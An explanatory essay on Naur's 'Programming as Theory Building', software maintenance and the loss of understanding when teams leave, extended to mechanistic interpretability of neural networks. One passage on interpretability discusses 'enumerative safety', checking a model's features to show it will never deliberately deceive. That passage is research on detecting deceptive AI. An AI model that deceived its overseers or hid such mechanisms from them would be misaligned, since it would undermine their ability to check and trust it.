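# Programming as theory building: what is lost when the people who understand a system leave

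## What does it mean to understand a program or a neural network?

In 1985, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur described programming as theory building. He argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers gain of their program, and that code and documents cannot replace it. If Naur was right, an organization can keep every file of a system and still lose the most valuable part of it when certain people leave. A similar worry applies to neural networks, the systems behind current AI. Nobody designed their inner workings, and researchers are trying to record them in catalogs and diagrams for others to use.

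### Programs after their release

A program starts as source code, which is text in a programming language such as Python or C. For many languages, a program called a compiler turns this text into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer executes. Programmers work on the source code and rarely touch the binary. Source code has names, comments and a layout that help people read it, and the compiler discards most of these.

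Work on a program seldom stops when its users get it. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), the final draft of the international standard for software maintenance, defines it as the "totality of activities required to provide support to a software system". This includes training and help desks as well as changes to the code. Software does not wear out as a car does, and repair is the smaller part of maintaining it. According to the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's handbook of accepted knowledge in software engineering, over 80% of maintenance goes into enhancing programs and adapting them. A program may have to change because an operating system is upgraded, a tax rule changes, or customers want something new.

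That percentage may not be reliable. The University at Albany's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* warns that most of what people know about maintenance comes from studies that are decades out of date, even though maintenance makes up much or most of the cost of software. The general picture, that software undergoes years of change at great expense, is not in dispute.

Meir Lehman and others studied this pattern for some twenty years and condensed it into eight "laws of software evolution", which the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* lists. One is that software grows less and less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it, and another is that it grows more complex unless someone works to prevent that. The law most relevant to Naur's argument is "conservation of familiarity". Under this law, developers, sales staff and users all have to keep their mastery of what the program contains and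 does, and they lose it if the program grows too fast, even if nobody leaves.

A development project typically lasts from a few months to a few years, while maintenance continues until the owner retires the software. Developers also resign, so many maintainers work on code they did not write. They have to rely on the code and its documentation, meaning the design documents, manuals, comments, and records of changes and decisions that people write about a program for other people. The IEEE Computer Society's *What is Software Maintenance?* calls good documentation from the development period "invaluable to maintainers", but it is often missing. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* explains that developers tend to have priorities other than the convenience of later maintainers, and lists missing documentation as a leading cause of difficulty in understanding programs.

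A handover is the transfer of responsibility for a system from one person or team to another. The guide calls this a "transition", in which the developers pass the software on in controlled steps. According to the guide, early contact between the two groups can lower the cost of maintenance. It also covers maintainers who arrive after the developers have gone and have to support the system at once, from the code, the tests and whatever documents exist. Leaving maintenance with the original developers avoids the handover, but fewer people then know the software, and their knowledge is lost when they leave.

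A legacy system is old software that is still in use and hard to change, often because few people understand it. Age alone does not make a program a legacy system, since a thirty-year-old program may be easy to change if its team understands it well. It may also take only five years for a program to reach the point where nobody dares to change it.

### What, how and why

A newcomer can know what a program does, how it does it, and why somebody built it that way. These are different pieces of knowledge, and they come from different sources.

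Suppose a town library has a program that sends notices about overdue books, but never on a Monday. A new programmer can learn this by watching the program send nothing on Monday and a double batch on Tuesday. The source code shows how this works: one line checks the day of the week and, on Mondays, queues the notices for the next day. Neither the program's behavior nor its code shows the reason, which is that borrowers return books through a slot in the door all weekend and the staff need Monday to check them in. A notice on Monday would annoy people who had already returned their books.

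Then the library buys a slot that scans each book as it drops. Anyone who knows why the Monday line was written can see that it is no longer needed. A programmer who knows only what the line does and how it works could delete it just as easily, but can't tell whether that is safe, and a careful one will probably leave it in for good. Or suppose the library keeps the old slot and the staff start checking in books on Tuesday instead. The program now sends wrong notices, even though its code is the same, because its correctness depended on when the staff checked in books.

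A ten-word comment next to the line would have settled all this, so the reason for a piece of code is not always hard to write down. It gets harder when a system has a million lines, when one reason depends on another, and when part of the explanation is a list of designs that somebody tried and abandoned. The dispute is over how much of the explanation can be written down in such cases.

Working definitions of understanding often leave out why a system is the way it is. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* uses "program understanding" to mean gaining a general knowledge of what a product does and how its parts work together. By Naur's stricter standard, a programmer who has the "theory" of a program can relate each part of it to the world, explain why each part is as it is, and fit a new demand into the existing design. For the library, that means connecting the Monday line with the slot in the door,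 defending the line to a colleague who wants to remove it, and knowing what to do about it when the scanner arrives. These three abilities are a usable test of whether somebody understands a program. They can also be used for a neural network, though they fit less well.

### Neural networks

A neural network consists of a great many simple units, called neurons, usually in layers. In a common design each neuron takes the numbers that come out of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

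a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The output, a, is the neuron's activity, which changes with every input. The weights are set during training. They stay the same from one input to the next and determine what the network computes.

An algorithm sets these weights, whereas a programmer writes code by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes the procedure for a language model, a network that produces text. The weights start out random. The model predicts the word that follows a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm then nudges the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times, and the model may have billions or even trillions of weights. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the work to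 growing a tomato plant, which people water and weed around without knowing how it works.

People write the code that lays out a neural network's layers and runs the training, and they choose the data and the objective. But according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers need to design only the training process, and they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. (Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out those mechanisms.) As the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* explains, ordinary software goes from a plan to source code to a binary, while a network goes from a training objective straight to its parameters, with nothing like source code in between.

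*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, compares a network's parameters to a compiled binary and the study of them to reverse engineering. The analogy is good up to a point, but an ordinary binary comes from source code that a person wrote for reasons, whereas a network's weights come only from training. Part of the explanation for any neuron is always that its weights helped to lower the error. We can still ask what job the neuron does in the network, but that is closer to asking what a kidney is for than to asking a programmer to defend a design.

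Researchers who have the model can read every weight and record the activity of every neuron. But as Quanta Magazine remarks, these numbers do not amount to an explanation, and they are little help in predicting what the model will do with a new prompt. Researchers can also alter the weights or the activity and watch what happens. In some cases they switched off one part of a model and other parts changed their behavior to take over its function, whereas no other line in the library's program would do the Monday line's job if it were deleted.

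For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely. This overlaps with Naur's third ability, changing a system well. It is stricter in one respect than anything Naur required, because few programmers could predict what their own program does on every possible input, but it does not require justification.

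### Features, circuits and the records of them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "curve" or "French text". A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Both terms, in this sense, come from *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). They spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that recognizes images, and found a family of curve detectors. Each becomes active when a curve of roughly the right size appears at a particular angle, and together they cover all angles. The weights connecting simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer to one of these neurons are arranged in the shape of its curve, so matching activity along the curve adds up.

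Olah and colleagues then tested their understanding much as a programmer might, by setting all the weights for a curve detector by hand, using only their account of the circuit. The result behaved much like the original, which is strong evidence that they knew how this part works. But it is one small part of one network, and its job is easy to put into words.

Many neurons are harder to interpret. One in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found nothing in common among the three. Neurons like this make circuits hard to understand. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the link between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

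The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons, and the patterns overlap only a little. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in several others, but this is tolerable as long as few features are present at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. When each was rare, it represented more. For full-size networks, they offered superposition as a hypothesis that fits what researchers had observed. They also said that they had no satisfactory definition of "feature" and worked with three provisional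 ones.

If the hypothesis holds, a list of a network's neurons is not a list of its features, and researchers have to extract the features by other means. They keep the results in two main kinds of record. The first, a feature catalog, lists a network's neurons or extracted features, with examples and a short label for each. These catalogs can be very long, and people other than their makers already rely on them. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) took ready-made explanations of 131,072 features of a Llama model from Neuronpedia, an online catalog, and used a language model to judge from those explanations which features relate to safety.

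A circuit diagram is a graph of how features or neurons act on one another to produce some behavior. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that attribution graphs, a recent kind of circuit diagram, explain a model's behavior only on one specific example. They regard interference as a central obstacle to explaining the model in general.

The most ambitious hope for such records is enumerative safety, which means showing that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) traces the idea to Elhage and colleagues, who wanted to be confident that a model will never, for instance, deliberately deceive. They recognized that a model that knows about the world has to represent deception, for example to follow a crime novel, so finding a "deception" feature proves little. It would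 be more useful to show that no such feature takes part in certain circuits, but a list of features is not enough to show this. Researchers have since extracted features, including some that relate to safety, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that work and cautions that it does not show any of these features to be useful for safety in practice.

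An outsider reading one of these catalogs is in much the same position as the new programmer at the library. The label gives some idea of what a feature responds to. The researchers who studied it may know much more, such as which examples did not fit, which other labels they considered, and how far they would trust the one they chose. They could have written some of this down, but perhaps not all of it. Can people understand a program or a network from its records if they never met those who made them?

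## What did Peter Naur argue in "Programming as Theory Building"?

Naur's nine-page *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) began as a keynote address in Copenhagen in August 1984 and contains no code or experiments. Naur starts with two stories about large programs, borrows a definition of "theory" from philosophy, and ends with advice that few software managers would have welcomed.

Naur had a long record as a programmer. Sestoft (2014), in *Early Nordic Compilers and Autocodes*, credits him, Jørn Jensen and Per Mondrup with the Nordic countries' first compiler for a high-level language in 1961 and a fuller one the next year. Naur also became Denmark's first professor of computer science, and in 2005 received the Turing Award, which the University of Copenhagen's *Peter Naur a founding father of computer science* describes as the most prestigious distinction in the field.

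Naur used "programming" to mean the whole job of matching some activity in the world, such as lending books, to operations on symbols that a computer can carry out. That job includes changing the program as the activity changes. He contrasted this with what he took to be the common view, in which programmers produce a program and some accompanying texts. A good text might well be enough if nobody ever had to change the program, but most of his argument concerns programs that do have to be changed.

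### Two cases

In the first story, a team that Naur calls group A had written a compiler for a language L, and it worked very well on one kind of computer. Group B needed a compiler for L + M, a modest extension of that language, on another kind of computer, and decided to build on group A's work. Under a contract, group A handed over full documentation, including annotated program text and a lot of written discussion of the design, and agreed to give personal advice.

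Group B worked out how to add the extensions and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, group A found that the proposals did not use facilities that were already in the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. Group B had instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design. Group A's members spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. With their help, group B got the compiler it wanted.

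Other programmers in group B's organization later took over the compiler without any guidance from group A. About ten years after the original work, a member of group A found that the old structure was still visible, but shapeless additions of many kinds had made it useless.

Naur concluded that the full program text and documentation had failed to convey the deeper insight into the design, even to a highly motivated team. That seems right, but the facilities that group B overlooked were described in the documents. In *Holding A Theory*, the programmer who writes as codepoetics infers that group B had the same information as group A, and that its problem was not knowing which parts mattered for the task. A page headed "How to add a new kind of statement" might have prevented some of the bad proposals. Group A's advice must also have consisted largely of words, so its members could express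 this part of their knowledge once they had a concrete proposal to consider. But the documents could not have covered a proposal that nobody had foreseen.

The ten years of decay are weaker evidence. Under Lehman's law of growing complexity, a program can decay in the same way even if its authors never leave. Naur does not report how group A's own compiler fared over the same years, the obvious comparison. Group A was also judging changes to its own design when it found fault with group B's proposals.

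His other story concerns a system for monitoring industrial production. The producer adapted it to each customer's sensors and display devices, and each installation had about 200,000 lines of code. The group of the producer's programmers who installed the systems and diagnosed faults had worked on the system full time for several years, starting when it was still being designed. To find a fault, they relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated program text, and they could not think of any further documentation that would have helped.

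Each installation also had its own programmers to run it. They received the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they regularly had difficulties. When they consulted the fault-finding programmers, it turned out that they had not adequately understood the existing documentation, and the fault finders could easily clear up the problem.

It is hard to tell which of the fault finders' advantages explains their success. They had been there during the design, had spent years on the system, and had presumably seen faults at many sites. Any group with that much practice would probably do better than the local staff, however good the documents were. They wanted no more documentation, but people who know a system well are poor judges of what a newcomer needs to read, and annotated program text is itself documentation. The case does suggest that some personal guidance is not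 always enough, because the local programmers had received it too.

Naur's evidence consists of two anecdotes, neither with a comparison group. He writes that the experience in each case was either his own or came from people with first-hand contact, without saying which. He selected the cases because, as he thought about them over time, they had come to seem "more and more significant" to him. The conclusion he draws directly from them is fairly modest. He says that, "at least with certain kinds of large programs", adapting and correcting the program depends on knowledge held by programmers who work with it closely and continuously. His later claims are much stronger, and he relies on philosophy to support them.

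### Theory as an ability

Naur took his notion of theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished intelligent activity from intellectual activity. People act intelligently when they do something well, such as fishing or telling jokes, and can notice their own lapses, correct them and learn from the example of others. Acting intelligently can't consist only of following rules, because a person can follow a rule well or badly. If following a rule well required a second rule, following that one well would require a third, and so on without end.

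Intellectual activity requires more than acting intelligently. An angler who catches plenty of trout is fishing intelligently. If she can also explain why she changed her fly at dusk, defend the choice to a friend who disagrees, and answer questions about it, she has a theory in Ryle's sense. The theory is the knowledge that lets her do these things. It need not be grand or abstract, and Naur gives the example of planning where to put the furniture.

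A theory in this sense also includes knowing where it applies. Naur's example is Newton's mechanics. A person who knows that force equals mass times acceleration doesn't yet have the theory. They must also understand how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognize other situations of the same kind. This point comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Structure of scientific revolutions*. He called the formula a "law-sketch", because physicists rewrite it for each type of problem. For a falling body it becomes

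mg = m · d²s/dt²

and for a simple pendulum

mg sin θ = −ml · d²θ/dt²

where m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, s the distance fallen, t the time, l the length of the pendulum and θ its angle. The general formula does not tell a student what to count as the force in a new situation. Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly and still could not do the problems at the end of it. According to Kuhn, they usually get past this by coming to see a new problem as like one they have already solved.

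Naur based his central argument on this kind of similarity. To have a theory, a person must be able to recognize which situations are alike in the relevant way. Naur held that nobody can state the criteria for this, any more than for the likeness between two faces, two tunes or the tastes of two wines. If so, no set of rules can express the theory, and a document can contain at most part of it.

Naur's conclusion depends mostly on the middle step, which he supports with comparisons instead of an argument. Kuhn was more careful. He advised against looking for a full set of criteria, but he denied that the ability to recognize similarities was "in principle" beyond analysis, and he was experimenting with a computer program to study a simple version of it. Philosophers have argued about this at length, but for many practical purposes it would be enough to make the weaker claim that people who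 know a program well can recognize more similarities than they would ever think to write down.

In Naur's view, a programmer's knowledge goes beyond the documents in the three abilities. A programmer who can relate a program to the world can name the aspect of the world that each part of the program text matches, and can also say how the program deals with any given aspect of the world, if it does. Most of the world is irrelevant to any given program, but deciding what is relevant takes knowledge of things outside the program.

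Programmers may justify part of a program by citing design rules, estimates or comparisons with alternatives. But they also have to decide which rules apply, and Naur thought that they ultimately base such decisions on their "direct, intuitive knowledge".

Finally, to fit in a new demand, the programmer has to see how it resembles something the program already does. The resemblance is between aspects of the world, and two pieces of code may look alike even when the aspects they deal with do not. Both groups of experts in Naur's stories knew more than others could learn from the documents, but only the compiler story clearly shows experts using this last ability. Neither story tests whether the experts could justify every part of their program.

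### A shop adds gift cards

Suppose an online shop sells household goods, taxed at 20%, and books, taxed at 5%. Its program adds up the basket, subtracts any discount coupons, adds the tax, then records how the customer pays. The shop now wants to introduce gift cards. A customer has a €20 gift card and a basket of household goods that costs €60 before tax.

If the program treats the card as a payment, the tax is 20% of €60, which is €12:

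60 + 12 − 20 = 52

If the program treats the card as a discount, it subtracts the €20 first, and the tax is 20% of €40, which is €8:

60 − 20 + 8 = 48

So the customer owes €52 or €48. Both versions run, and the old code doesn't show which is right, because nobody had gift cards in mind when they wrote it. The code even makes the wrong answer tempting, because a gift card resembles a coupon. The customer types in a number that stands for an amount and an expiry date, so a programmer could reuse the coupon function in an afternoon.

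Someone who has the theory of this program knows that the coupon function is for discounts the shop gives and the payment function is for money it receives. Somebody has already paid the shop €20 for the gift card, so the card is more like cash than like a coupon. To see this, the programmer has to know what the two functions correspond to in the world and why they are separate, so Naur's third ability depends here on the other two.

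Real tax rules draw the same distinction. Bloomberg Government's *Black Friday Deals Trigger Complex Value-Added Tax Calculations* (2025) notes that whether an offer is a voucher or a discount changes both when the tax is due and how much is owed. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2016/1065* (2016), a voucher is an instrument that a seller must accept as full or partial payment, and those that only give a discount fall outside the voucher rules. Tax on a "multi-purpose" voucher is due when the customer redeems it. Our shop's card is multi-purpose because it buys goods taxed at different rates, so the right answer is €52.

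A third possibility is that the place of supply and the tax are already known when the card is sold. The directive then treats the card as a "single-purpose" voucher, and the tax is due at that sale. If our shop gave up books and sold only household goods, in one country, its new cards would be single-purpose vouchers. The €20 price of a card would include €3.33 of tax, which the shop would report at once. At the checkout the customer would still owe €52, but the shop would have only €8.67 of tax left to report. The unchanged program would still report €12, so the shop would pay the €3.33 twice. A manager who decides to stop selling books has no reason to think of the gift-card code, and nobody could learn of the decision by reading the code.

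This example supports only part of what Naur claimed. The right similarity was not in the program text, but, as with the library's Monday line, a short comment could have supplied it: "Coupons only. Customers have not paid for these." The European Union wrote its criteria down in a few paragraphs, but people still had to decide what the criteria covered. The European Commission's *On the application of the VAT rules for vouchers* (2024) describes a Stockholm case about a city card that gave its holder various services for a limited time, up to a certain value. It took a 2022 ruling from the EU's Court of Justice to establish that such a card could count as a multi-purpose voucher. The written criteria had narrowed the question, and the judges could give reasons for their answer, but someone still had to examine the card and recognise what kind of thing it was.

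### The cost of changing a program

Naur questioned the common expectation that software should be cheap to change. Experience with other complicated products does not support it, since hardly anyone modifies a television set, and altering a building costs so much that it is often cheaper to demolish it and start again. He thought people expected software to be different because a program is text, and text is easy to edit. But easy editing makes changes cheap only if editing is the main expense. With the gift cards, typing the new lines takes a few minutes under either version, and most of the expense is in finding out which lines to write.

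Programmers can try to prepare for change by making a program flexible enough to handle new circumstances without modification. Naur had no objection when this was easy. In general, though, someone has to design, build, test and describe each flexible feature, and the work is useful only if the expected change comes. Our shop's programmers might have prepared for ten new kinds of coupon but not for gift cards.

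Naur then explains how a program can decay even when every change to it is correct. There are usually many ways to produce a desired behavior. Some extend the design naturally, while others are patches unrelated to it, and users may not see the difference. Suppose a programmer has sent the gift cards through the coupon function, and the shop's accountant complains that the tax on the €60 basket is €4 too low. The quickest fix is to add 20% of the card's value back to the tax. The tax is then €12 and the customer owes €52, which satisfies the accountant.

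The next customer buys €30 of household goods and €30 of books, and uses a €20 gift card. The tax should be €6 on the goods and €1.50 on the books, for a total of €67.50, which leaves €47.50 to pay after the gift card. If the patched program treats the card as a discount spread evenly over the basket, it calculates €5 of tax on the remaining €40, adds its €4 correction and charges €49. Someone will probably add another patch to fix this. A version that treated the card as a payment would have needed no correction in either case.

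For this reason Naur insisted that every modification be grounded in the theory of the program. He also held that qualities such as simplicity and good structure make sense only in terms of the theory, because they compare the actual text with other texts that would have had the same effect. This seems too strong to me as a general rule for code. A stranger can spot a function that runs to 3,000 lines, or wonder why a checkout program adds 20% of a gift card to the tax. But the stranger may miss a simpler version that the existing design would have allowed, as group B did.

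He also suggested that, in a certain sense, only programs are modified, not theories, since a person who has the theory must already be prepared for the questions that lead to changes. That is hard to accept, because the shop's programmers might have understood every line of the checkout without ever having heard of single-purpose vouchers. They would have had to learn about these before they could change the program properly.

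### Methods and staff

Naur thought that no programming method could be right for the main activity of programming, which he saw as building a theory. Many people at the time hoped that better methods would solve the problems of software. He defined a method as a set of work rules for what programmers do, in what order, in which notation, and which documents they produce at each stage. He argued that a person's theory has no built-in parts or order, and that the person can present it in many ways, depending on the question. So there can be no fixed sequence of steps for building it, and because it cannot be expressed, there is no correct notation for it either.

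What is true of the finished theory may not hold for the process of building it. Some sequences of work might help programmers build a theory, even if the finished theory has no sequence in it. Similarly, someone who knows a city well doesn't carry one particular route in their head, but some walks will teach a newcomer the city faster than others.

Naur considered two objections. The first was that programming should be scientific and so follow something like the scientific method. He replied that writers such as the philosopher Paul Feyerabend and the biologist Peter Medawar had shown that the idea of a method guiding scientists was mistaken. The second was that published accounts reported success with particular methods. He answered that nobody seemed to have studied this satisfactorily. Doing so would have required controlled experiments, which were expensive, and most publications simply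 described a technique and recommended it. He did think methods were useful in education, where programmers can learn from model solutions and from principles for structuring large systems.

Naur's complaint about the missing experiments was fair, but it also applies to his own recommendations, because he offers no controlled comparison for any of them.

If the main result of programming is knowledge in people's heads, an employer cannot treat programmers as interchangeable. Naur criticized a study of a large commercial system that described many modifications in detail but did not consider whether they depended on the background of the 500 programmers, such as how long each had worked on the project. He wanted programmers to have permanent positions and a status like that of engineers or lawyers. He thought they should learn by working on concrete problems under guidance, though he left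 open how far theory building can be taught.

Naur still held the central point of *Programming as Theory Building* more than 25 years later, when he told an interviewer that developing a program means building up "a certain understanding, a theory". *Adding Methodological Testing to Naur's Anti-formalism* (2012) quotes the remark from a 2011 book.

### Life, death and revival

Naur proposed to describe programs as living or dead. A program lives as long as a team that has its theory controls it, and above all controls its modification. It dies when that team dissolves. A dead program may still run and produce useful results. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. For Naur, reviving a program means that a new team rebuilds its theory. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), in which the strongest AI model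 passed all ten "software revival" tasks, seems to use "revival" to mean getting old software to work again, which is a different achievement.

To keep a program alive, a team has to pass on its theory to newcomers. Naur compared this to teaching someone to play an instrument. Besides reading the program text and documents, newcomers have to work closely with people who have the theory, do the relevant work under their supervision, and discuss with them how the program relates to the world and where its limits lie. Even then, problems arise as members leave and people with different skills and backgrounds replace them.

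If nobody who understands a program is left, Naur says that rebuilding its theory from the documentation alone is "strictly impossible". This follows from his earlier claim that nobody can express the theory. If so, the documents don't contain it, and a reader cannot get it out of them. But he concedes that the need to revive an entirely dead program will probably be rare, because it is hardly conceivable that anyone would give the job to new programmers with no knowledge of the original team's theory.

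He gives no figures, and the guess may have been more reasonable in 1984, when most programs were young. The guess also narrows his claim considerably, because many programs are somewhere in between, with one of six original developers remaining, or a retired one who can still be reached by phone. Naur has no name for this state, though he says a description of a program should indicate how far people with its theory are still in charge.

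A few lines after "strictly impossible", Naur advises attempting revival only in exceptional situations, because it is costly at best and may lead to a theory that differs from the original and conflicts with the program text. This advice would be unnecessary if revival could never succeed. The passage makes better sense if a new team cannot recover the original theory from documents but may still build one of its own that fits the text more or less well. A newcomer at the library in the earlier example might decide that the Monday line exists to spare the mail server. That explanation would fit the code but lead to the wrong decision when the library bought its scanner.

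Naur recommends discarding the existing program text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, instead of trying to revive the program. He thought this more likely to produce a viable program, at no higher cost and possibly a lower one. He argued that building a theory to fit someone else's text is slow and frustrating, and that the new programmers will feel torn between loyalty to that text and the different ideas they are developing. His advice to rewrite is the least supported in the paper. Neither of his stories involves a rewrite, and group B succeeded by reusing an old compiler, with help from the people who had written it. Evidence from actual projects is needed to settle whether rewriting costs less.

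Naur's argument about revival depends on how much of a theory can be put into a text, and people still disagree about that. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) quotes Naur but claims the opposite. It points out that AI coding agents retain nothing between sessions, and concludes that the theory of a program has to be stored outside them, mainly in the code. People can inspect and run the part of the theory that is in the code, but it is unclear how large that part can be.

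## Is it true that a program's theory cannot be written down?

Naur doesn't distinguish between three claims about why documents fail. The first is that programmers have not written their theory down, the second is that doing so would take too much work, and the third and strongest is that it is impossible, because the theory "could not conceivably be expressed". If any of them were true, we would expect a new team to struggle even with a full set of documents, so group B's troubles with the compiler don't help us choose between them.

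Most of Naur's practical advice needs only the weaker claims. An employer who replaces a team loses what the team did not write down, whatever the reason. Training newcomers beside people who know the program makes sense if it is cheaper than writing everything out, though Naur never estimates either cost. His preference for rewriting dead programs is also partly a judgement about cost.

Two of Naur's conclusions do depend on the strongest claim, that nobody can express a theory. He concludes that no notation can be the right one for a theory, and that nobody can rebuild a theory from documents alone. The step to the second conclusion is doubtful even if the claim is true, because readers can build a theory from a book that does not contain it. Physics students, for example, get much of their grasp of mechanics by solving printed problems that do not state what the students learn from them.

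Steven Meyer objects in *Adding Methodological Testing to Naur's Anti-formalism* that Naur's position cannot be tested because it depends on human psychology. This seems a fair criticism of Naur's strongest claim. If a document fails to convey a program's theory, a critic of Naur can always ask for a better one, and if a document succeeds, Naur can answer that its readers built a new theory of their own. The claim therefore depends largely on Naur's two philosophical arguments.

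### Rules for following rules

The first argument is Ryle's regress. Ryle was attacking "intellectualism", the view that knowing how to do something consists in knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs the argument in several ways, one of which has these premises:

- Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
- Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
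- To use their knowledge of a fact, a person has to contemplate that fact.

Suppose a programmer renames a function. She uses her knowledge of how to rename functions, which by the second premise is knowledge of a fact, so she has to contemplate that fact. But contemplating is also something she does, so she needs to know how to contemplate the fact, which means contemplating another fact, and so on without end. She would never rename the function. People do act, so at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the second.

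*Knowing How* (Stanley and Williamson, 2001) defended the second premise and rejected the others. In their view, the first holds only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. Contemplating a fact may be no more intentional than tripping. Against the third premise, they cited the philosopher Carl Ginet, who pointed out that people leaving a room turn the doorknob without formulating any thought about doorknobs.

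Their positive argument came from grammar. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper". Knowing where to find the newspaper is knowing a fact that answers "where?". By analogy, knowing how to play is knowing a fact that answers "how?", namely that a certain way of playing is one she could use herself.

Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replied that people might contemplate facts unconsciously, so the doorknob example proves little. He also offered his own regress argument. Grasping a fact requires understanding the concepts in it. Understanding some concepts may consist in knowing further facts, but if this were true of all concepts, nobody could ever start. At some point a person must simply be able to do something, such as apply "red" to red things. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, still describes Stanley and Williamson's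 account as "highly contested".

The question about programs does not depend on whether Ryle and Noë are right. If they are, people need some abilities that no text can supply, but that is as true of cookery books as of compiler documentation. A cookery book can't give its readers the ability to follow instructions, but people can cook from it because they already have that ability. The regress stops at any skill that the writer and the reader share. Group B's members were programmers too, so the regress gives no reason to think that they could not have learned from a text what group A knew.

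Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, it does not follow that documents are enough. An instructor can point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a learner, "That is a way you could swim." The learner then knows this fact but may still be unable to swim. Some intellectualists answer that a swimmer knows the same fact in a special, practical way, but Glick argues in *Practical modes of presentation* (2015) that this does not solve the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carlotta Pavese compares this practical way of knowing to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations a system can already perform. If she is right, whether written instructions are enough depends on what the reader can already do.

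A later version of the regress, which the encyclopedia credits to Brian Weatherson, is closer to Naur's concern. People can be more or less intelligent in applying the right maxim to a situation, even when they don't deliberate. Naur similarly argues that no list of design rules can fully explain when to use each one. But a programmer can still write down which rule she applied to a particular piece of code, and why.

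### Likeness without criteria

Naur's other argument is that nobody can state the criteria by which a programmer sees that a new demand resembles an old one. The sociologist Harry Collins supported a similar point in *The TEA Set* (1974), with a better argument than Naur's comparisons to faces, tunes and wine. He considered the x of school algebra, which means the same in chalk as in print, and on any day of the week. But it stands for different numbers in different problems, and a capital X is sometimes another symbol altogether. As the list of rules for x gets longer, it starts to look like a list of every past use of x, which doesn't tell a reader how to interpret the next one.

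That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could state criteria for every future case, but maintainers need far fewer. Where the criteria run out, a writer can give examples. Group A could have described ten past changes to its compiler, along with the proposals it rejected and its reasons. A reader might then recognize an eleventh case as similar even if nobody had stated what the similarity was. Readers will sometimes extend the examples wrongly, with no colleague there to correct them. Such correction is an advantage of working with people, but the need for it doesn't show that the knowledge can't be written down.

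Face recognition is an awkward example for Naur because neural networks can now do it. A file of weights can take the place of the criteria, even though nobody can read the criteria in it.

Naur's own definition also presents a difficulty, because it implies that anyone with a theory can answer questions about it. People give most of their answers in words, which someone could write down. Nobody can write down in advance the answers to all the questions that might come up, so the claim that a theory cannot be written down is plausible if it means the complete set of answers. It is much less plausible as a claim about any particular answer that a maintainer needs.

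### Copying a laser

Collins's main evidence came from physicists who were trying to copy the TEA laser. This gas laser works at atmospheric pressure, where an electric discharge tends to form an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory got one working in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

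Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning one that already had a working laser, or by taking on someone from it. One group outside his sample built what seemed to be an exact copy, could not get it to work and gave up.

One reason was that some scientists held things back from competitors. One told Collins that he gave visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Another reason was that the experts didn't understand their own lasers. One admitted to having four conflicting theories of how they worked.

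The electrodes show another kind of failure, in which scientists had the equations but did not know how little precision mattered. The laboratory that supplied the design gave equations for the electrodes' shape and implied that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both sets worked. Collins estimated that the scientists who struggled could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the other British laboratory.

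Later papers were more detailed, and one included scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it first phoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know whether the laboratory would succeed.

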